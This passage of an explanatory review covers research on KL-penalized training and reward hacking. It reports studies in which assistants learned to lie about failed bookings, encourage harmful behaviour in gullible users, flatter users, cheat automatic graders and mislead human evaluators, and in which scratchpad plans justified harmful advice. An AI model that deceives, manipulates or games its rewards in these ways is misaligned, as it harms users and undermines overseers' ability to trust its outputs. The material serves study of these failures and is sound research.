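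### Why imitating safe people is not enough

The experiment accompanies a theorem about an idealized imitator that observes how trusted people act and considers every computer program that might describe their choices. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, and programs that predict the people's actions well gain weight. The imitator then averages all the programs' predictions according to their weights. This method, called Solomonoff induction, idealizes careful and open-minded prediction, and no real computer can run it.

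The theorem concerns what happens after an event that has never occurred before, such as the first booking with a newly founded airline. The argument has five steps:

1. Take any program that fits the people's record, and write a twin that acts exactly like it until the new event occurs. From then on, the twin pursues reward almost optimally.
2. The twin is longer by at most some number of bits, Δ, because it has to describe the event, the reward function and a target level of reward. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
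3. The event has never happened, so the twin and the original have made identical predictions about everything the people did. No past data can separate them, and the ratio of their weights has not changed.
4. Every program has such a twin, so the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.
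5. The KL divergence of the reward-seeking policy from the imitator is then at most Δ × ln 2 nats.

If the twin's additional instructions take 100 bits, the limit is 69 nats for everything the policy does from then on, however long it runs. A policy can also imitate people until the event happens, which leaves its whole budget for afterwards.

The argument doesn't depend on how the trusted people behave, so the limit is the same even if they never misled anybody. More data helps very little. As the record grows, new events take longer to describe, but there is always some new event still to come that has a short description, such as a clock reaching a round number for the first time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

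The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but a real training run may not find it. Concluding that near-optimal reward is harmful also requires assuming that the reward is flawed and that the agent is clever enough to exploit the flaw. The experiment supports only part of the argument. The trained policies did amplify a simple behaviour, silence, to which the reference model gave too much probability. But silence is simple for reasons other than being optimal, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not confirm that near-optimal policies are simple because they are optimal.

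If an ordinary assistant's reference policy was trained on many transcripts of failed bookings, it has learned fairly precisely how rarely staff lie about them. In unfamiliar situations, such as with a new tool or an unusual kind of user, it has less relevant training data and may give misleading replies much more often than the people it learned from.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, developed earlier in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a hypothesis about the demonstrator only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all hypotheses ranked at or above it. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability the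 imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

Suppose two hypotheses about a company's staff remain. Under one, they falsely confirm a failed booking 1% of the time and otherwise report the failure honestly. Under the other, they always report it honestly. The pessimistic imitator gives a false confirmation zero probability and an honest report 99%, and it asks for help in the remaining 1% of cases. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the two hypotheses and so give a false confirmation some probability.

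If α is small enough, the true description of the staff is very likely to stay on the list forever. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the staff would. Lower reference probabilities make log-ratios larger, so a policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the staff. A budget of 10 nats from the imitator therefore keeps the policy within 10 nats of the staff. If the staff never confirm a failed booking, neither will any policy with a finite divergence from the imitator.

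As the imitator learns, its probability of asking for help falls toward zero, because the cubes of that probability have a finite sum over all time. But in some situations there may be no policy with a small KL divergence from such a cautious reference, and the trained system must then be allowed to stop and wait for a person. An assistant with millions of users would need many people on call.

A greater obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute the imitator for a language model. Training produces a single predictor, not a ranked list of weighted hypotheses. Several separately trained models might approximate the list, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every plausible hypothesis. They therefore could not run an experiment with a pessimistic reference policy.

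Cohen and colleagues also expect the method to limit how far a system can surpass people. In a LessWrong discussion of their work, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants a system to do what people can't. Another argued that rewards extend to new situations further than behaviour does, since a person can recognize a cure for malaria without being able to find one. A third compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, which fool a classifier through tiny changes, and suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, such as to a summary of the text as well as to its tokens. A summary reading "the teacher ignores the student" would probably be far more unusual than any single blank line, but the suggestion is untested.

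Pessimistic imitation would also protect users only from behavior that the demonstrators never show. People who write example answers sometimes flatter, reassure without grounds or hide a mistake. A faithful imitator would give these habits a positive probability, and reinforcement learning on user ratings could still amplify them.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Cohen and colleagues presented their work at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the silent-teacher experiment. Several groups have since tested KL penalties against flawed rewards in other settings, and their results partly support Cohen and colleagues' pessimism.

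*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the reward model instead of the imitator. Its method fine-tunes the reward model so that it no longer overestimates unfamiliar answers. Policies trained against the corrected model performed well without a KL penalty, even though they ended far from the reference policy. Against an ordinary reward model, the policy trained with a KL penalty did much better than the one trained without. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that steering training toward regions where the reward model is more accurate worked better than a KL penalty. Both methods correct for errors in the reward model, but neither corrects for users' mistaken approval.

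*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) is the closest recent test of the penalty itself. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge built from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a larger model as the gold standard. They tried no KL penalty and KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policies exploited the training judge to a similar degree at every weight.

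*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studied models that learn to cheat an automatic grader during reinforcement learning. The untrained model never cheated in the tests. After training without a KL penalty, it cheated in 49.8% of cases under one test prompt, so a base rate too low to measure had offered little protection. Raising the KL weight did reduce the cheating, but mostly by preventing the model from changing at all. Accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's, and most of the benefit of training was lost.

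## Training against simulated users who can be influenced

The teacher that learned to stay silent exploited the way a classifier scored blank text. In the experiments of Williams and colleagues, a language model plays the user and rates the assistant, so the assistant can raise its ratings by agreeing, encouraging or lying, as it could with real customers. Of the work discussed here, these experiments come closest to testing whether modest training teaches a model to influence users. But they measured training in rounds rather than nats, so using them as evidence about KL distance requires some reconstruction.

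### Four kinds of conversation

The researchers built four environments:

- In *therapy-talk*, a user describes a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft and hopes for encouragement to carry on.
- In *booking-assistance*, the user meets the failed booking that has served as the example throughout.
- In *action-advice*, a user wonders whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking or skipping medication. After the assistant replies, another model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the simulation draws the outcome at random from that estimate. Users who go ahead enjoy it, which tends to raise their later ratings.
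- In *political-questions*, the wording of a question reveals the user's ideology, and the user prefers answers that share it.

Therapy and political conversations contained one reply from the assistant, and the other two kinds contained two replies. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations across 28 narrower scenarios. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did the rating instead in action-advice conversations, where the researchers found Llama too unrealistic.

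The assistant also started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. Before the new training, it showed almost no problematic behavior except in some action-advice conversations. In booking-assistance, the hidden error message often included an explicit instruction not to give the user false information.

### One round of training

Real products mostly collect single clicks, not comparisons between two replies to the same message. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from separate examples labelled good or bad. They ran it in rounds:

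1. The current assistant talks with a fresh batch of simulated users.
2. The training code ranks the conversations by the users' ratings.
3. The top sixteenth become good examples, the bottom sixteenth become bad examples, and the code discards the rest.
4. One pass of KTO over these examples produces the assistant for the next round.

The two sixteenths stand in for thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, because the simulated users were very bad at following instructions to click only occasionally.

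KTO uses the same implicit reward as DPO, β ln(π/π_ref), and compares it with the average implicit reward of the policy's own replies, which is β times the KL divergence. For a good example, training increases

$$\sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} - D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

and for a bad example it decreases the same quantity. The curve σ flattens at both ends, so the push on a good reply weakens as the reply becomes much more probable than it was under the reference policy. In this way β acts as a KL weight.

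Most runs used β = 0.1, which constrains the model only weakly. The update toward a good reply keeps more than a third of its full strength even when the reply's log-ratio exceeds the average by 22 nats. Raising a behaviour's probability from one in a thousand to certainty takes only 6.91 nats, so the behaviour could become dominant long before the constraint had much effect.

Williams and colleagues do not state which model is the reference in each round. Measuring from the previous round's model would let the total distance from the initial model grow without limit, though with β this low the choice would matter little in the first few rounds. They also report no KL divergence from the initial model and no comparison of penalty strengths, so their results can't show how manipulation varies with either.

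The published settings allow a rough estimate of the amount of training. Each round samples 160 openings per environment. If "environment" means one of the narrower scenarios, the four booking scenarios supply 640 conversations a round, of which 40 become good examples and 40 bad ones. With two replies per conversation and a batch size of 16, a round makes at most ten updates to the model's weights. Each scenario has 3,200 openings and no opening appears twice, so a run can last at most 20 rounds. The learning rate falls by a tenth after every round, so later rounds change the weights less.

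### Ratings before and after

The researchers trained each assistant until its ratings stopped rising, then evaluated the highest-rated version because a developer would probably choose that one. All therapy users in the table are gameable.

| Environment | Average rating before | Average rating after | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 4.3 | 8.6 | Encouraging drug use, theft or violence |
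| Booking-assistance | 2.9 | 8.3 | Claiming that failed bookings succeeded |
| Action-advice | 8.4 | 9.5 | Leaving out risks so that users go ahead |
| Political-questions | 6.8 | 9.6 | Agreeing with even the most extreme views |

GPT-4o-mini judged the conversations for harm, and the share it labeled harmful rose to 100% in the most harmful therapy scenarios. It was inconsistent in milder scenarios such as overspending, where it labeled encouragement harmful only if its input included a note that the user was gullible. These shares are therefore less exact than they look, and the users' ratings, which come directly from the simulation, are easier to compare.

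Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. By the count above, that is a few dozen updates in booking-assistance, which is a very short run. The behaviour became more extreme as training went on, so stopping early would at least have made it milder. But the developer could not have used user ratings to decide when to stop, since they were highest when the manipulation was well established.

Training also sharply increased problematic behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, although Williams and colleagues tuned the settings less for these models.

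Learned behaviour also carried over between environments. After training on action-advice alone, the assistant lied consistently about failed bookings, and its booking ratings rose from 2.9 to 7.7. After therapy training on gameable users, its political ratings rose to 9.6, as high as those of the assistant trained on political questions. Transfer in the opposite direction often failed, and booking training slightly lowered the therapy ratings. Where behaviour does transfer, counting the nats for each harmful behaviour separately overstates the safety margin, because one shift towards pleasing the user can produce several harmful behaviours.

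### How far one round can move the assistant

In a simplified version of this training, every conversation opens the same way and the assistant learns to copy the top sixteenth of conversations exactly. No reply can be more than 16 times as common among the selected conversations as it was before, so the new assistant's KL divergence from the previous one is at most ln 16, or 2.8 nats, for a whole conversation. For comparison, best-of-16 sampling has a divergence of 1.8 nats.

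Steps of this size add up quickly. If false confirmations always earn top ratings, copying raises their share from 0.1% to 1.6% after one round, 26% after two and 100% after three. A behaviour with a base rate of one in a million would need five rounds to reach 100%. The KL divergence after five rounds is at most 13.9 nats, about what Stiennon and colleagues measured for their largest summarization policy on a single short summary.

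Real rounds can change the assistant less than this simplified version does, because a single pass over a few dozen examples does not copy them exactly. Users also open conversations differently, so selection partly favours users who are easy to please instead of replies that please them. But KTO also pushes the assistant away from the bottom sixteenth, which can change it more than copying would. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues trained only on the best conversations, using ordinary supervised learning. This is close to the simplified version, and it led to similar behaviour, but more slowly and less reliably.

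Training can reinforce only replies it has sampled, but this limit, described earlier, protected users less than expected. In 640 conversations, a lie with a one-in-a-thousand chance per conversation has a 47% chance of appearing at least once, and a one-in-a-million lie almost never appears. So either the safety-trained model produced harmful replies more often than one would expect from its good conduct, or training reached them through milder replies that were already common. The researchers suspect something like the second explanation, in which KTO is good at finding subtle changes to harmless replies that raise the rating.

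The size of the reward gap also matters. In booking-assistance, ratings rose by 5.4 points, roughly the advantage of a false confirmation over an honest report. Suppose a developer used these ratings directly as the reward, with a KL penalty and a base rate of 0.1% for lies. By the tilting formula, lies would make up at least half of replies for any β_KL below about 0.8 points per nat. Holding them to 1% would take a β_KL of 2.3. At that weight, the odds of a reply that was better by a full rating point would rise by only about 50%, so the assistant would learn little else from its users. In action-advice, where ratings rose by only 1.1 points, a much weaker penalty would restrain influence equally well. Penalties can restrain influence that raises ratings modestly, but influence that raises them as much as these lies did is hard to restrain without also giving up most of the benefit of training.

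### Gameable users as a 2% minority

Many real therapy users would not be gameable, so Williams and colleagues also trained on mixed populations. The opening of each conversation included notes, presented as the assistant's memory of earlier sessions, that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising everyone else sensibly.

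In one example, the researchers gave this assistant the same message twice, from a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as willing to explore his anger, the assistant suggested looking into its causes. When the notes described him as believing the chatbot to be infallible, it told him to yell more often.

A developer would notice little of this from the ratings. When 2% of users were gameable, training raised their ratings from 4.3 to 6.5 and other users' ratings from 6.8 to 7.1. Averaged over all users, the gameable users contributed 0.04 points to the improvement and the others 0.34. The KL divergence needed for such targeting is also small on average, for the reason given earlier.

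When only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant gained about half as much with them as an assistant trained only on gameable users. But the number of gameable conversations probably matters more than their share, because the assistant has to see enough of them to learn the pattern. In a product with a million users, 2% would be 20,000 people.

Targeting also requires the assistant to recognize which users are gameable. When the assistant was trained only on gameable users, other users' ratings of it fell from 6.8 to 1.4. Encouraging a gameable user therefore gains about 4.3 points and encouraging any other user loses about 5.4, so encouragement raises the expected rating only when the user is more than about 55% likely to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, the assistant needs evidence that increases the odds about sixtyfold to reach that threshold. Notes that call the user gullible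 can provide it, but a single ordinary message may not.

Williams and colleagues tested weaker cues, with half of the users gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the assistant learned the harmful behaviour faster than with notes about gullibility. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" made the safety-trained model more careful. In another version, the only cues were subtle differences in the opening message. The assistant struggled to tell the groups apart in one turn but did better with two. In a third version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the assistant could distinguish them only by their later replies. In the last two versions, 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users were harmful.

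Those last figures come from a population in which encouragement earns nearly as much reward as honest advice even without any cue. With 2% gameable users and equally faint cues, the incentive would mostly favor honest advice. The researchers expect the proportions to depend on how common gameable users are. Long-term memory in chat products weakens this protection because it gives the assistant much more information about the user than a single message does.

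### Safety data and filters

The researchers tested two remedies that a developer might try before accepting a strict KL limit. One was to add ordinary safety training by mixing in, in every round, examples from public datasets of human judgements about harmless answers. These examples made up as much as three quarters of the training data in some runs, but they reduced harmful behaviour only slightly.

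The assistant's scores on standard tests improved after training. The model trained on therapy-talk with added safety data scored 0.06 on a test of whether it gives up correct answers under pressure from the user, compared with 0.14 before any user-feedback training (lower is better). Its probability of producing toxic text, in a test with 25 attempts per prompt, fell from 12% to 4%. The assistant trained with 2% gameable users and no safety data scored 0.13 and 10%, slightly better than the original model on both. None of these tests includes anything like a gullible user in a therapy session, so they did not detect the harmful behavior learned in training.

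The other remedy was to filter the training data, using GPT-4o-mini to remove selected conversations it classified as harmful. The researchers compared four versions: a yes-or-no question, a long list of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked reliably.

In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned to produce harmful replies from the borderline ones that remained. Training that rewards slightly more encouragement in each round can therefore produce behaviour that no single example showed. This is good evidence that training can produce an extreme behaviour even when it is rare at first, provided that milder versions are common and users rate them a little higher.

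In booking-assistance, filtering stopped the lies, but the assistant learned instead to talk users out of booking, as in the remark about New York's weather. The filter model's input included the failed tool call, and its instructions named concealed errors as an example of deception, yet it often let these conversations through. These nudges are ordinary sentences that an honest travel adviser might also write, so they are probably closer to the reference policy than outright lies. A KL penalty, like the filter, would therefore restrain lies more than nudges.

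Reading the assistant's reasoning would not have been a dependable safeguard either. Williams and colleagues took an assistant trained with 10% gameable users and gave it a private scratchpad for planning its replies. Although it had never trained with a scratchpad, its plans nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In one deliberately extreme test, the notes included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, and 19 of 20 sampled replies still failed to advise against taking it.

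### What the simulation leaves open

The best evidence in these experiments that limited optimization is protective comes from longer conversations. The theory of influenceable users, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, predicts a stronger incentive to manipulate when the assistant can first change the user and benefit later. In exploratory runs with up to 10 turns, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two turns. Williams and colleagues attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make long-run manipulation more effective. That is plausible, but for now the result is consistent with the hope that slow manipulation, which needs many coordinated steps, is further from the reference policy than a quick lie.

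The users were also simulated, and the researchers wrote their preferences into the prompts. One prompt describes a gameable user with a spending problem who wants the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, and the prompt for booking users describes them as disliking errors. The researchers acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The booking tool failed every time, and harmful actions in action-advice consistently led to happier users. Real customers would sometimes discover that they had no table or had lost money, and some would come back to complain.

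The simulated ratings were also less noisy than real clicks. The code averaged all ten possible scores, weighted by the probability that the user model gave to each, instead of drawing one rating at random. Real clicks include noise that this procedure lacks, such as a thumbs down from someone whose page loaded slowly. With real clicks, a sixteenth of the conversations would contain more noise and less signal, so the same number of rounds should move the assistant less in any consistent direction.

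Williams and colleagues reply that their case needs only a small minority of real users who reward harmful behaviour, and that such a minority is plausible. Some people want validation, some judge a reply before its consequences appear, and nobody can see a hidden tool call. This is a good argument that the incentive exists in practice, but a weaker one about how quickly a model would learn from it. The "few rounds" figure comes from training on simulated users with consistent tastes, and nobody ran the equivalent experiment with real users. The researchers considered that too costly and, for conversations about addiction or violence, ethically doubtful. They point instead to a concurrent study in which human evaluators were misled, which the next section discusses.

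### Later work with simulated users

Developers have since become more interested in training assistants with simulated users, and researchers now study the simulators themselves. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that uncalibrated simulators tend to agree with the assistant's mistakes, and that a policy can exploit this to win approval without doing the task. Its remedy is to train the simulator as well, so that it behaves more like real people.

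A more realistic simulator would make experiments like these more informative, but the model would still have an incentive to influence users. If real users can't see a failed tool call, accurately simulated users can't either, and they will also reward the model for lying about it. Calibrating the simulator to real users removes only the influence strategies that work on language models but not on people.

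*MIMESIS* (2026), which trains user simulators on human conversations, tested how well assistants generalize across nine simulated users, all language models. Transfer to human users remains untested, and simulators from different model families may share biases. The paper's metrics cover task performance and simulator realism, but not users' autonomy, trust or long-term welfare, so an assistant that learned to make its users dependent could score well on all of them.

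## Human raters: sycophancy and misleading answers after ordinary amounts of training

Williams and colleagues wrote their simulated users' weaknesses into the prompts. Other researchers have measured how much modest optimization exploits real people's weaknesses. The best-measured case is sycophancy, in which an assistant tells users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate.

### What human judgements reward

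Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

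To test whether human judgements encourage sycophancy, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published comparison data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, and a regression used these features to predict which answer people had preferred. The regression was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

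A six-point edge is small in one comparison, but its effect on a policy depends on the KL penalty. If a reward model learned the edge exactly, agreement would add ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24, to the reward. By the tilting formula, this would multiply the odds of agreement by 1.3 at a β_KL of 1 and by 11 at a β_KL of 0.1, other things being equal.

Sharma and colleagues also used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling to optimize answers against the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. As they optimized harder, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They suggest this happened because the reward model gave higher scores for several features, including agreement. Best-of-n sampling still produced less truthful answers with this reward model than with a modified version that scored each answer as if the user had explicitly asked for the truth.

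### The condition for sycophancy to grow

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimization pushes sycophancy up and when it pushes it down. They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief. Let A be 1 if a reply endorses that belief and 0 if it does not, and let p be the reference policy's rate of endorsement. For the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective, the change in that rate is

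$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{ref}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{ref}}\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta_{KL}}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Sycophancy rises exactly when endorsement of the false belief has a positive covariance with the weight exp(r/β_KL) among the reference policy's replies. Because the endorsement indicator A is either 0 or 1, this covariance equals p(1−p)(m₁ − m₀), where p is the probability that the reference policy agrees, m₁ is the average weight of agreeing replies, and m₀ is the average weight of the others. The factor p(1−p) is largest when the reference policy agrees half the time. If it almost never endorses the false belief, mild optimization can increase endorsement only slightly.

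When the penalty is strong, the exponential is nearly a straight line, and the change is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta_{KL}} \times (\text{mean reward of agreeing replies} - \text{mean reward of the others})$$

This is the mean-gap condition. If agreeing replies earn more reward on average, even the weakest optimization raises sycophancy. If the reference policy endorses a false belief 30% of the time, agreement earns half a point more reward, and β_KL is 2, the formula predicts an increase of about 5 percentage points.

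Even a small KL divergence from the initial model increases sycophancy if agreement correlates with reward. At small distances, the divergence is about Var(r)/(2β_KL²), and sycophancy rises by roughly ρ√(p(1−p)) × √(2·KL), where p is the initial rate of agreement and ρ is the correlation between agreement and reward. With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, a divergence of 0.02 nats adds nearly 2 percentage points of sycophancy, and half a nat adds about 9. The increase is proportional to √KL, as Bai and colleagues found for reward. A KL penalty makes the increase smaller, but sycophancy still begins rising as soon as reward does.

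Stronger optimization can also reverse the effect on sycophancy. In a version of Shapira and colleagues' counterexample, every agreeing reply earns 1 point. Nine in ten corrections earn nothing, and the tenth is so clear that it earns 5. Corrections average 0.5 points, so a strict KL penalty leaves the assistant slightly more sycophantic than its reference policy. Once the penalty weight β_KL falls below about 3.3, the clear corrections become common enough that sycophancy drops below its starting rate.

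### From biased raters to a biased reward

Optimization amplifies a bias in the reward, so Shapira and colleagues ask how the bias gets there. Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that one answer beats another equal the difference between their scores. A reward model can learn how much agreement is worth only from mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited, the average reward gap between the two answers in these pairs equals the raters' average log-odds of choosing the agreeing one.

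That average can favour one kind of answer even when raters choose the other kind in most pairs. Suppose 20% of agreeing answers are absurd, and raters choose these only 5% of the time but choose the rest 65% of the time. Agreement then wins 53% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction. This happens because raters reject the absurd answers much more strongly than they prefer the other agreeing answers.

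To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess or a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the replies. For all three, the supportive replies had the higher average score on about 30 to 40% of prompts. Because the two sets of instructions also produced different tones, the higher scores may partly reflect a preference for encouraging language.

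The researchers then ran best-of-n sampling with a different policy and the same kind of reward model. Sycophancy rose with n on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. In a separate comparison, a Llama-3 model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning with PPO than before it. The best-of-n test shows that a gap measured on one model's answers predicts how sycophancy changes in another's. It is weaker evidence about human raters, because a reward model both defined the two groups of prompts and picked the answers. Still, the split explains why Sharma and colleagues could see sycophancy rise on some tests and fall on others under the same reward model.

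### The closest policy that is no more sycophantic

A developer could limit the damage by increasing β_KL, but that would slow useful learning as well. Shapira and colleagues instead look for the policy closest in KL divergence to the standard penalized optimum, among all policies that endorse false beliefs no more often than the reference policy does. There is exactly one, and ordinary training reaches it with a corrected reward, r − λA, where

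$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta_{KL}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

If agreeing with the user earns exactly half a point more than correcting them in every case, the penalty λ is half a point and cancels the advantage. If optimization would have reduced sycophancy anyway, λ is zero and does not change the policy. Computing λ for each prompt is impractical, so the paper also derives a single λ for all prompts with a false belief, which keeps the average rate of sycophancy steady.

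They have not tested the correction in training. It needs a detector that reliably recognizes agreement, and optimization would tend to find replies that endorse the user's view without triggering the detector, for example through selective framing. Papadatos and Freedman showed in 2024 that subtracting an agreement score from the reward lowers sycophancy under best-of-n, which supports the general approach but not the claim that this version sacrifices the least.

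The correction also holds sycophancy only to the reference policy's level, so it does little if the reference policy is already sycophantic.

### Sycophancy before reinforcement learning

In 2022, Perez and colleagues measured sycophancy against the number of RLHF steps. Their result, as summarized in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), was that large pretrained models already agreed with a user's stated opinion and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this. Findings from 2023 conflicted. Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in large pretrained versions of Google's PaLM, and instruction tuning increased it. The blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy.

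Yao and colleagues think that researchers disagreed partly because they were measuring two different behaviours. They tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. In one setting, the question included a claim such as "I think the answer is B". In the other, the user objected after the model had answered.

Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the question, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger known to be unreliable. In comparisons of ten pairs of such suggestions across models and datasets, the pretrained and final versions ranked the two suggestions the same way in 196 of 200 cases. When the user merely doubted a correct answer, however, the three pretrained models that could be tested this way gave it up at most 20% of the time at nearly every level of certainty. The released models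 gave up more than half of their least certain correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones.

This behaviour appeared with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which a model learns from example answers, before any preference training. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT model gave in most often, and preference training reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate grew at every stage. The tests used only single-letter answers and two-turn conversations, but the results suggest that reinforcement learning is not the only cause.

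The study also corrects a common measure, how often a model changes its answer. A model changes its answer only if the user's suggestion outweighs the initial lead of the model's own answer, and training after pretraining multiplied these leads by between 2 and 20. Released models therefore changed their answers less often than pretrained models when the question contained a claim, even though the claim influenced them about as much or more. A developer who counted only changed answers would have concluded that training made the models more independent.

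In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on three open model families at every training stage. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question after a rebuttal. The second measures how often it sides with the user's opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, where 50% is neutral. The third scores personal advice for excessive validation, evasiveness and acceptance of the user's framing.

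| Test | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
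| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, but the average change over all nine was only about 0.3 points. SFT usually made models more likely to agree with opinions and to flatter, and most of that increase remained after preference training. The largest increase after SFT, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. That stage rewards answers that a program can check, so it is hard to attribute the increase to raters who liked agreement.

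The rebuttals here included arguments and citations, not just doubt, which may explain why the pretrained models' high scores on abandoned answers seem to contradict Yao and colleagues. Where the two studies overlap, both find that preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to give in and the OLMo models more likely to, so the training recipe matters more than whether preference training was used.

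Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. In all three model families, the preferred answers in the preference data scored higher than the rejected ones, as Shapira and colleagues' account requires. Preference training therefore seems to push models toward sycophancy, although other effects often cancel this one.

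The study does not show that human approval plays no part in sycophancy. Frontier models that had already gone through preference training wrote a sizable part of the SFT data, so the new models could have picked up sycophancy learned from raters through these example answers. Yang and colleagues say they can't rule this out. The three models are also small.

The KL penalty does not discourage sycophancy that the reference policy already has. The reference policy is usually the SFT model, and if that model already sides with the user 85% of the time, the trained policy can do the same at zero divergence. The largest increase from preference training in the table, from 84.8% to 92.0%, requires a divergence of at least 0.024 nats by the formula given earlier. Any KL budget large enough to allow useful learning would also have allowed this increase.

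### Wrong answers that people accept

A model can easily learn to agree with a user, because the user has said what he thinks. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the harder case of making a wrong answer look right. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its answers, and another model of the same size to write programs for algorithmic problems. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the answers people approved were correct.

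For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general user preferences from the ChatbotArena website. For programming they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They did this to imitate their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

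They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers the model gave before and after training, using 250 questions per task. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten, and both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
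| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
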